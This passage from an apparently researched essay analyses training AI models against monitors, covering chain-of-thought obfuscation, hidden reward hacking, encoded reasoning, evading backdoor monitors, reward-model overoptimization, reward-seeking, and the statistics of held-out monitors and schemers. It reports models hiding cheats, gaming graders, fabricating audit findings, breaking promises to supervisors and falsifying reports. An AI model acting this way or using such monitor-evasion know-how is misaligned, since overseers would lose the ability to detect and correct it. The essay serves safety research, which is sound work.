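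They are aligned if writing text that scores well makes the model do computations that also improve its output. For instance, if a grader rewards sound steps in a mathematical solution, a model that writes sound steps will also reach the right answer more often.

Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that conflicting rewards would reduce monitorability, orthogonal ones would leave it unchanged and aligned ones would improve it. They tested this on two tasks. The first was a coding task that involved planting a backdoor, a deliberate hidden flaw, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the second, a model had to follow a series of coin flips and report the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. They tried several reasoning rewards on each task and classified each reward before training. Some models learned through ordinary reinforcement learning.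 Others learned in context, adapting to rewards shown in the prompt while their weights stayed fixed.

Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the orthogonal and aligned ones. In the coin task, one conflicting reward penalized length, which led the model to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence. The results give stronger support to the prediction that conflicting rewards reduce monitorability than to the prediction that aligned rewards improve it, since the main finding under aligned rewards was that monitorability didn't drop.

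Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimize. Models strongly tend to write down their reasoning, and only a lot of training pressure stopped them.

### How one penalty can both reduce cheating and hide it

The formula for the tilted policy in the sequential detection game explains why OpenAI's penalty had two effects at once. Training with a reward and a penalty for drifting from the original model multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Under strong pressure, only the highest-reward responses keep any noticeable probability, and their probabilities stay in the same proportions to one another as before training.

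Suppose that at the start of training, 50% of an agent's attempts at a task are open cheats, 1% are hidden cheats and 49% are honest. Every cheat passes the tests, and any attempt that passes gets a reward of 1. The monitor flags all the open cheats and nothing else, and each flag subtracts 1 from the reward. Only hidden cheats and successful honest attempts then get the top reward. If all the honest attempts pass, hidden cheats and honest attempts start out in a ratio of 1 to 49, so the final policy cheats 2% of the time. The table shows what happens when fewer honest attempts pass.

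| Honest attempts that pass at the start | Final cheating without the penalty | Part of it that the monitor misses | Final cheating with the penalty, all of it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 91% | 2% | 17% |
| 1% | 99% | 2% | 67% |
| 0% | 100% | 2% | 100% |

Undetected cheating rises in every row, but total cheating falls in the first three, most of all where honest work often succeeds. In the last row, the penalty only hides the cheating, which makes it a pure case of the conflict Kaufmann and colleagues describe. The forger in the forensic games is always in the last row, because a forger can't produce a genuine item. OpenAI's agent probably faced a mixture of tasks, since it solved more of them honestly and hid its cheating on others.

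The table assumes that training finds the best policy and that the model already produces some hidden cheats when training starts. If it never produces them, training can't reinforce them, and the same penalty eliminates cheating on tasks where honest attempts sometimes pass.

Further evidence that honest success matters comes from Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small model to solve programming problems without any written reasoning, so their results concern the incentive to cheat and not the disguise of reasoning. A program earned 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and the model could cheat by overwriting the tests. One of their monitors was artificial. It gave the right verdict 90% of the time, and its errors were random, so the model couldn't learn to exploit them. With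 a penalty of 3 per flag, a cheat earned on average

3 + 0.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

When cheating typically broke out, the model could solve about 35% of the problems honestly. An honest attempt then earned about

0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

By the same calculation, honest work earns more reward than cheating as long as it solves more than 20% of the problems. Easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. All the unmonitored runs ended in cheating when the model began with a 20% success rate, but only 60% did when easier problems raised the starting rate to 49%.

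### Experiments that seemed to disagree

The classification explains much of the disagreement between other experiments. Anwar and colleagues used a monitor penalty that conflicted with the task reward, which a model could earn by hard-coding answers or giving any negative number. Their models learned to hide the exploit. Their reward for informative reasoning encouraged the opposite. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), models that lost reward for certain content in their reasoning learned to encode it and still relied on the encoded text to solve the task.

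Process supervision means grading a model's reasoning steps instead of only its answer. Kaufmann and colleagues associate it with aligned rewards, but in the 2025 experiment it produced encoded reasoning. The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of grading. Rewarding correct steps encourages text the model needs anyway, while forbidding necessary steps encourages the model to use them without showing them.

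*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that OpenAI researchers trained two models, each about the size of o4-mini, to be less monitorable. One earned reward for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability fell sharply, at first mainly because it wrote much less. Later in training, the length settled but monitorability kept falling, and some of its reasoning consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". The other model lost reward for mentioning any of three topics, including cheating on its tasks. Its monitorability fell in only one of 13 evaluations, the impossible coding tasks, and only slightly. OpenAI suspects that this penalty had little effect because the three topics rarely came up during training.

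Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* found no successful disguise of reasoning, even though the researchers were trying to produce it. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to plant backdoors in code while evading monitors. The model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors when the monitor saw only the finished code, and to argue that the backdoor was harmless when the monitor also saw the reasoning. When it had to get past both monitors, it couldn't use its reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting the one that read the reasoning. The rewards conflicted by design, so the classification predicts obfuscation, but the result fits Kaufmann and colleagues' second finding, that such rewards are hard to optimize.

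A report of "no obfuscation" can therefore mean either that the rewards didn't conflict, or that they conflicted and the model failed to satisfy both. Only the first explanation gives a developer much reason to expect the same result from a larger run or a more capable model.

OpenAI found no lasting decline in monitorability during two frontier training runs, those of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, though it dipped noticeably in the middle of the Codex run. These runs are a third case because OpenAI applied no direct pressure to the content of the reasoning. In both runs, monitorability largely followed the amount of reasoning the models wrote.

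The same incentives seem to matter when a monitor reads a model's internal activations, a case the classification doesn't cover. Whether Cundy and Gleave's models became honest or evasive depended partly on the lie detector's accuracy. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, coding models learned to evade deception detectors, but combining a large enough monitor penalty with a strong drift penalty made them honest.

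### Can a developer classify a reward in advance?

Kaufmann and colleagues successfully predicted when a reward on the reasoning would conflict with the reward on the output, but they had designed the tasks and knew what the output reward required. A developer with thousands of training environments doesn't know every way to earn the reward. Penalizing talk of cheating looks harmless if honest work is the only way to pass the tests, but it conflicts with the output reward if a loophole earns more. OpenAI's team learned about its two loopholes only after the agent had started using them. A developer who knew about all the loopholes could close them and would have much less need for the penalty.

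The class can also change while the reward formula stays the same. Suppose a model needs five tokens to record each coin flip, and a length penalty applies only to reasoning longer than 200 tokens. Recording 30 flips takes 150 tokens, so the penalty is orthogonal, but recording 60 takes 300, so the penalty conflicts with the task. A more capable model that could track several flips at once might stay under the limit, but it would also write out less of its reasoning.

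Some cases are hard to classify even in principle. In deliberative alignment, a developer trains a model on examples of consulting written safety rules in its reasoning before answering. The essay's guess is that this is fairly well aligned with the output reward, because the examples contain both good reasoning and good answers, but it describes the argument as vague. It also tentatively suggests that rewarding legible reasoning may be roughly orthogonal to most output rewards, while penalizing signs of cheating may conflict with them.

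Pressure on reasoning may also come from a part of the reward that isn't usually thought of as rewarding reasoning. A drift penalty discourages text that the starting model would rarely have written, and a well-behaved starting model rarely writes plans to cheat. Open models trained on coding tasks with known loopholes learned to cheat both with and without a drift penalty. Those trained with the penalty were more likely to cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, even though the penalty contributed only about 2 to 3% of the training loss. Applying the penalty only to the code, and not to the reasoning, roughly halved this mismatch. The drift penalty that helped keep models honest in *The Obfuscation Atlas* can therefore also encourage them to leave cheating out of their chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that penalties on outputs can affect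 reasoning too.

Reasoning can also be opaque from the start, or become opaque without training against a monitor. In Anwar and colleagues' mathematics and Lean environments, the reasoning diverged from the answers when models were trained on the task reward alone. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found low monitorability in models trained on rewards for the wrong behavior. The highest score was 0.34, on the scale where a coin-flipping monitor gets 0.25. The monitor mostly failed by missing cheats, and in some coding runs the reasoning had shrunk to short, uninformative phrases. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised two versions of the score by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average.

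The classification is therefore more useful for identifying risk than for ruling it out. A developer who can see that two rewards conflict has good reason to expect trouble, but rewards that look orthogonal may still conflict through a loophole the developer hasn't found yet.

### Does slow learning protect a large training run?

If conflicting rewards are hard to optimize, a training run might end before the model learns to satisfy both. This depends on how many attempts the run contains. Suppose one attempt in a million includes a successful hidden cheat. A run of 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of containing one, while a run of ten million would contain about ten, and training can reinforce each of them.

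Small experiments can end before a model starts hiding its cheating. Under the monitor penalty, Anwar and colleagues' coding model cheated less for about the first 400 steps and only then learned to hide its cheating, so an experiment that stopped at step 300 would have looked like a success.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally exposed models' reasoning to graders, the models that score attempts during training, in large runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's discovery that some of its graders had seen the reasoning, which affected 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error at Anthropic, which exposed about 8% of chains of thought and affected Claude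 Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A grader that can see the reasoning doesn't necessarily penalize anything in it, so it is unknown how much pressure, if any, these errors put on the reasoning.

OpenAI found no sign of damage. Letting graders see the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The company also deliberately put pressure on reasoning in smaller experiments. In all but one, the pressure affected more samples than in any of the released models, and it still didn't substantially change the properties the researchers measured.

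Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and thought the evidence removed about 80% of the concern raised by the error. The remaining doubt came from the size of the training run, which the reviewer roughly guessed at ten trillion tokens. If graders saw the reasoning in 1.5% of trajectories, and it changed their verdict in 1% of those, which OpenAI's comparison was too coarse to rule out, grading would have put pressure on the reasoning across 1.5 billion tokens. The reviewer thought it plausible that 1.5 billion tokens was still more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of how quickly monitorability declines has used.

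A change could also be too narrow to show up in the general monitorability score. Suppose the model mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or 15 in every million trajectories overall, and the grader penalized it each time. Over a long training run, the model might stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning and its score stayed the same. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they considered this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or something similarly concerning at about 3%. In that case, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful action, but the developer would have lost an early sign that something was wrong.

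Delaying cheating can still be valuable if the model learns to do the work honestly in the meantime. As its honest pass rate rises, hidden cheating has less of an advantage. Wong and colleagues saw something like this with their easier problems, where cheating began about 70 steps later on average. When they extended those runs from 400 steps to 800, the cheating rate barely changed, so the easier problems had done more than postpone cheating.

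When a model can't solve a task honestly, longer training only gives it more chances to find a way to disguise its reasoning. More capable models may find one sooner. Kaufmann and colleagues' models were slow to satisfy conflicting rewards because they tended to write down what they were doing, but newer models have more control over what they write. GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about the content of its reasoning in 93% of attempts in the UK AI Security Institute's test, so it may need much less training to learn the same disguise when a reward conflicts with its task.

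## What happens if only outputs and behavior are penalized?

Penalizing only a model's outputs and behavior still puts some pressure on its reasoning, though less than penalizing the reasoning directly. The model can also learn to satisfy the output monitor instead of behaving well. In at least one large training run, rewards for results seem to have taught a model to do whatever it believed its grader rewarded, even against its developer's wishes.

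After its coding agent learned to hide cheating from a monitor that read its reasoning, OpenAI proposed penalizing only outputs. The monitor that affects the reward would never see the chain of thought, so a second monitor could read it as a held-out check.

### How much pressure can an imperfect judge take?

Output monitors and reward models are both imperfect judges of a model's work. A reward model is a language model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use its scores as the reward in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a developer can train a model toward higher scores before its answers get worse.

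Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with six billion parameters replaced the human raters, and its scores counted as the true quality of an answer. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models, both with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, and tracked the true quality of its answers. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the smaller model picks the one it scores highest.

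In both cases, true quality first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the starting policy, in nats. The gain in true quality was close to

d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n sampling

d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning

where α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly further optimization erodes it. Each method has its own α and β.

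For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers gives barely more true quality than choosing from four. The judge's score keeps rising down the table because the best of more answers scores higher on average. A developer who watches only that score can't see where true quality peaks.

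Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike any in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the judge learns to favor length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants. A code monitor that associates thorough comments with honest work could fail in the same way. Random errors in the judge can't explain the fall. If the errors were independent of true quality, just as variable, and both followed a bell curve, half of every gain in the judge's score would be real, so true quality would keep rising, only more slowly than the score.

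Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More training data helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The policy's size mattered less than one might expect, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

A penalty for drifting from the starting policy had the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy from moving as far along the curve but didn't raise the curve. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by contrast, a strong drift penalty helped make models honest when the monitor penalty was large enough. The two experiments measured different things, and Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on the training settings.

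### What has held up since 2022

The numbers are now dated, since the policies were GPT-3 models. Gao and colleagues considered these models too weak to manipulate a judge on purpose, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge of true quality, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the evidence is stronger for the peak than for the exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original work never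 found a precise law for the amount of preference data. Such a law would tell a developer how many more labels a given amount of optimization requires.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the benefit of retraining the judge. If a developer divides the optimization into k equal rounds and retrains the judge before each one, the gain in true quality increases by

β · d · log k

This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. With α = 1 and β = 0.5 for reinforcement learning, a policy that moves 25 nats from its starting point (d = 5) gains 0.98 with a single judge and 2.71 if the developer retrains the judge halfway. The formula exaggerates the benefit of very frequent retraining, because it gives the first tiny step of each round an unrealistically large gain.

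Current models still exploit judges that see only their outputs. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first rewarded it for findings a judge considered concerning, and then for a yes-or-no verdict on targets with a planted behavior. These rewards taught the auditor to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it hadn't established.

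A judge that compared two investigations of the same target was harder to exploit. The researchers also had to include targets with nothing planted to keep false alarms low. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. A better judge can therefore help, even if the policy trains against it.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested four kinds of loophole, including rewards a model could tamper with and tasks in which it graded itself. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

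### How an output penalty reaches the reasoning

Training against a monitor can change a model's chain of thought even if the monitor never reads it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this happens.

One way that penalizing outputs can change a model's reasoning is generalization. The same network writes both, so a habit it learns in one can spread to the other. Suppose an output monitor penalizes a coding agent whenever its final message mentions skipping a test. Training makes the agent less likely to write such phrases in the message, and the same weight changes may make them less likely in its reasoning, though the agent may still skip the test.

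The other is reinforcement of the reasoning that comes before a clean output. Each token a language model writes depends on the tokens before it, so an agent that has just written "skip the tests" in its reasoning is more likely to repeat the phrase in a code comment or its final message, where the output monitor can see it. Bland reasoning makes a clean output more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the reward to the whole attempt, including the reasoning, so it reinforces bland reasoning too.

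The size of this effect depends on how much the output reveals about the reasoning. Among attempts that cheat and earn the same task reward, the advantage of bland reasoning is

λ · (flag rate after frank reasoning − flag rate after bland reasoning)

where λ is the penalty per flag. With invented numbers, suppose the output monitor flags 60% of cheats that follow frank reasoning and 20% of those that follow bland reasoning. If λ is 1, bland reasoning earns 0.4 more on average. If the monitor flagged both equally often, the advantage would be zero, although generalization could still change the reasoning.

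Selection has the same effect. Suppose half of the agent's cheating attempts have bland reasoning, and the developer trains the agent to imitate only the attempts that pass a monitor that reads outputs but not reasoning. The monitor passes 80% of the cheats with bland reasoning and 40% of those with frank reasoning, so bland reasoning makes up two-thirds of the cheats that remain. After another round, it makes up 80%.

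### Can a developer block the spillover?

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* introduces two mitigations that achieved a Pareto improvement in monitorability and task performance over regular training with an output penalty. This doesn't imply that the reasoning stayed as informative as it would have been without any penalty.

In principle, a developer could limit generalization by using one set of weights to write the reasoning and another to write the output. Habits learned in writing the output would then not carry over directly to the reasoning. Reinforcement depends on which text gets credit for the reward, so to limit it, the developer could train the reasoning on the task reward alone and apply the monitor penalty only to the output. In the example above, frank and bland reasoning would then earn the same credit.

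A penalty that affects only the output can't directly discourage a decision to cheat that the agent makes while reasoning. The agent might learn to plan a cheat and then write honest code, which would make its reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior. It might also learn to carry out the plan less visibly.

Spillover doesn't always cause measurable damage. OpenAI rewarded outputs throughout its training of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max and found no lasting decline in monitorability. But ungraded reasoning can still be unreadable, as Anwar and colleagues' mathematics and Lean experiments showed. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed random words and nonsensical phrases into their reasoning before giving coherent answers. A developer therefore has to measure how readable the reasoning is during training, even if no grader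 scores it.

### Learning what the grader rewards

A model can respond to output rewards by learning about the grader, the program or model that scores its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because, whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends, a reward-seeking model acts the same way as a model that follows the developer's intentions.

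*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes a late version of OpenAI's o3 that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Prompts like this can reveal reward-seeking but can't measure it reliably, because a capable model may recognize the conflict as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one case and followed the user. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what models believed by training them on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another learned the reverse. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader rewards, their code will differ.

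The documents had to set two authorities against each other. In early trials that described only one authority's preference, models inferred that the others shared it, so a change in style didn't show which authority they were following.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, saved at different stages of one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed much less change, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The trend was clear on short programming tasks but mixed on some others.

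Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, which it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. These beliefs changed the early checkpoint's rate by 16 percentage points and the late checkpoint's by 78. If the researchers had tested only models that believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint would have looked more honest than the early one.

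A second honesty test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The method also gave sensible results on two models whose training the researchers knew more about, both of which Redwood Research had trained to cheat by editing test files. In the first, a version of GPT-OSS-120B, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the second, a version of Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. This agreed with Redwood's independent judgment that the first model had taken to cheating more strongly.

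The main result comes from a single training run and may not apply to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its behavior enough to reveal it. Højmark and colleagues needed many revisions to make their documents work, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

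Reward-seeking would weaken an output penalty in a way that a better monitor can't fully fix. The penalty could teach a model which behavior its grader penalizes without giving it any reason to avoid that behavior elsewhere. Developers usually respond to such problems by adding training cases in which the grader rewards something other than the intended behavior. But once they correct the grader for those cases, a reward-seeking model can predict the new grades and earn the same reward as an honest one.

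### Would more varied training help?

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training could make reward-seeking more likely, because working out what earns reward can succeed in many environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors, has since introduced a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Researchers can use it to test arguments like this one.

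The variety of training environments could affect which tricks a model learns. Suppose a developer runs a million attempts, and one in a thousand uses a trick that works only in its own environment. With ten environments, each gets 100,000 attempts, and its trick turns up about 100 times. With 10,000 environments, each gets only 100 attempts, and its trick has about a 10% chance of turning up at all. Suppose also that in one attempt in a thousand, the model starts by considering what the grader checks. That habit turns up about 1,000 times in either case. If lessons carry over between environments, training can reinforce the habit every time it succeeds.

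*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy model. In each environment, a policy can reason about the reward or rely on a skill specific to that environment, and either approach can eventually earn full reward. Reward-seeking takes over if it starts out more successful or improves faster. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to take over.

This result depends on reward-seeking helping on average and transferring to new environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task doesn't make reward-seeking more effective on it, which the essay calls unrealistic. One commenter objected that reward-seeking might depend on ordinary skills, so improving those skills directly could be an easier way to earn reward. The commenter added that arithmetic also works across many environments and has nothing to do with seeking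 reward. Varied training should favor careful checking and other useful general skills for the same reason, so the hypothesis isn't an argument for narrow training.

### What protection is left?

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward still removes the most direct incentive to disguise it. In the earlier example, the output penalty gave bland reasoning an advantage of 0.4 among cheating attempts. If a monitor instead read the reasoning and flagged 90% of frank plans and 5% of bland ones, the advantage would be 0.85. A developer can estimate the indirect pressure by comparing how often the output monitor flags misconduct after frank reasoning and after bland reasoning, but this requires another way to identify the misconduct.

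Penalizing only outputs and behavior does not protect the output monitor. As with a penalty on reasoning, training may replace visible cheats with honest work or, if honest attempts often fail, with hidden cheats. The monitor would flag almost nothing in either case.

A held-out monitor of the reasoning could tell these outcomes apart, provided the agent still writes down its plans. Reward-seeking makes it less certain that the agent will. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in deployment as a kind of grader, so a model that has learned to satisfy graders might also adapt to a monitor that never affected its reward. GPT-6 Astra wrote less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Comparing a model's reasoning with and without such a warning is a useful check, but the model may not believe the warning. Training copies of the model on documents that describe different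 monitors could avoid some of that suspicion, as long as the copies don't recognize that their beliefs have been altered.

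## When is it worth training against a monitor?

Training against a monitor lowers the risk of hidden misconduct only if it produces far more models that behave well than models that hide their misconduct well. A developer usually can't tell which kind it has produced without another monitor that wasn't used in the training. Much of the dispute is therefore about which monitors to keep out of training, and how to act on a monitor's findings without turning them into a training penalty.

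### How well the training has to generalize

The first section's filtering example began with 30% aligned models, 60% that scheme in ways the monitor can catch, and 10% that scheme in ways it can't. But training may change models as well as filter them. A model that learns not to scheme in ways the monitor can catch might become less inclined to scheme at all.

The generalization coefficient R measures this effect. It is the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers after training, divided by the same ratio before training. If the ratio goes from 3:1 to 6:1, R is 2. A pure filter has an R of 1. R falls below 1 if training favors the schemers, for example because the monitor is easy to fool and the model learns that fooling it is rewarded.

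Let A, D and U be the shares of aligned models, detectable schemers and undetectable schemers before training. If training removes every detectable schemer, the share of undetectable ones becomes

U / (U + R · A)

This is no higher than U only if U + R · A is at least 1. Since A, D and U add up to 1, the condition becomes

R ≥ 1 + D/A

With the shares above, R has to be at least 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3.

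| R | Aligned after training | Undetectable schemers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% |
| 6 | 95% | 5% |

Even at R = 3, training does not reduce the share of undetectable schemers. For that share to stay the same, the aligned share has to grow by all 60 percentage points freed by removing the detectable schemers.

The more models the monitor catches, the larger R has to be. Suppose there are always three aligned models for every undetectable schemer. If 20% of all models scheme detectably, R has to be about 1.3, but if 80% do, it has to be about 6.3. R is larger in the second case because more of the models have to change into something else. The additional examples of scheming should make for better training, but they also show more exactly what the monitor can detect.

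D is the share of models that are flagged, however many times each is flagged. A developer could estimate it by running the monitor on several separately trained versions, such as abandoned release candidates. D would be 10% if one version in ten produced a thousand flags and the rest produced none, but 60% if six in ten produced one flag each.

The monitor passes both A and U, so it can't tell them apart. The 10% in the example is an assumption about what models of that capability can do. If the true shares were 10% aligned and 30% undetectable, R would have to be 7. R is just as hard to measure, so the condition mostly replaces the vague question of whether to train with the narrower question of how well the training generalizes.

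The condition also counts only undetectable scheming as harm. At R = 1, training cuts the total share of schemers, detectable and undetectable, from 70% to 25%, which is worthwhile if both kinds are equally dangerous. Suppose a detectable schemer does a fraction c of the harm that an undetectable one does, because the monitor usually catches it in time. Expected harm is then proportional to 0.1 + 0.6c without training and 0.25 with it, so training helps if c is above 0.25. c might be near zero for a developer that monitors everything closely, and near one for a developer that is about to hand over critical work with little supervision. The second developer could reasonably train even though undetectable schemers become more common.

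Detectable schemers also have some value because they can help convince other people that the risk is real, and their frequency may indicate how common undetectable schemers are.

### What a held-out monitor can still reveal

Once a developer has trained a model until a monitor stops flagging it, the absence of flags is weak evidence that the model behaves well. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore proposes using some monitors for training and holding out the rest for evaluation. The held-out monitors are less informative the more often they fail in the same cases as the training monitors.

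Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of an agent's cheats and never raise false alarms. The developer trains against one of them until it flags nothing, which leaves only cheats of the sort that it misses. If both monitors have a miss rate of m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the held-out monitor catches this share of the remaining cheats:

(1 − m) · (1 − ρ)

| Cheats that both monitors miss before training | Correlation | Remaining cheats that the held-out monitor catches |
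|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.375 | 50% |
| 16% | 0.75 | 20% |
| 20% | 1 | 0% |

Before training, the held-out monitor catches 80% of cheats in every row, so testing it alone wouldn't reveal the difference. The developer has to run both monitors on the same set of known cheats and count how many get past both. Without that count, the held-out monitor's results are hard to interpret. A 4% flag rate after training means the agent is cheating in 5% of attempts if the monitors are independent, but in 20% if the correlation is 0.75.

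The formula assumes that training removes the cheats the first monitor catches and leaves the others in the same proportions. Training can also produce new cheats. Two monitors that read the same chain of thought might fail independently on old cheats, then fail together once the agent stops writing its plans down, as OpenAI's coding agent did. A monitor that reads actions is therefore a safer check on a chain-of-thought monitor than a second monitor that reads the same reasoning. A developer could test this by training a copy of the model against one monitor and measuring how much worse the others become at catching the remaining misconduct.

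The developer could also train against the second monitor. Suppose cheats and successful honest attempts are equally common at the start, and training removes every cheat that a training monitor catches. If the monitors are independent, training against one leaves a cheating rate of 17%, and the other catches most of the remaining cheats. Training against both lowers the rate to 4%, but neither monitor catches any of the cheats that remain. If the monitors have a correlation of 0.75, training against both still leaves a rate of 14%. An independent second monitor is thus more useful than a correlated one, whether the developer trains against it or keeps it out of training to catch the remaining cheats, but the developer has to choose between these uses.

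Even a monitor that never affects the reward can lose its value through repeated use. If the developer adjusts the training after each failed test and keeps whatever passes, the developer is selecting against the monitor. The essay cites Beren Millidge, who likens this to the statistical problem of multiple comparisons, in which testing enough hypotheses will make one look true by chance. Millidge suggests scrutinizing models more closely when they have been through more rounds of fine-tuning.

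### Choosing among finished models

In the first section's example, a model that passed had a 50% chance of being aligned if the monitor was saved for a final test, compared with a guess of about 10% if the model was trained against the test. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains the gap with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence and pays the first who can. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so the first person to walk past looks up the translation.

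Adding a second, independent test with the same error rates would raise the chance from 50% to 90%. The developer would then have to train about 11 models for each one that passes both tests, instead of between five and six.

These figures assume that each attempt independently has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model. Suppose instead that there is an 80% chance that no available method works and a 20% chance that each one works half the time. The base rate is still 10%, but a developer who keeps trying until a model passes ends up with an aligned one only 18% of the time.

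Earlier failures lower the chance that a passing model is aligned. That chance is 50% if the first model passes, as before, but only about 10% if four models fail and the fifth passes, because four failures suggest that no method works. A developer who uses a monitor this way should report how many models they discarded.

A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues against sharply separating measures used for training from those held out for testing. Ordinary training objectives already include many measures that correlate with alignment, and some are more useful for training than for testing. Choosing whether to train on a measure affects both how many models a developer has to retrain and how well it can measure the result.

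In the same example, whether training against a monitor helps depends on how well the final test works afterward. Suppose the training raises the base rate of aligned models from 10% to 30%, and a different monitor provides the final test. If that test's error rates stay the same, a model that passes has a 79% chance of being aligned. But if the training also teaches misaligned models to pass the test half the time, the chance falls to 44%, lower than it would be without training against a monitor.

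### Repairing the training instead

A monitor's flag can also lead a developer to the fault that rewarded misconduct. OpenAI's team fixed the two bugs that its coding agent was exploiting, which removed the reward for exploiting them, whether openly or in disguise. Penalizing an agent for flagged behavior reduces only the reward for exploiting bugs openly.

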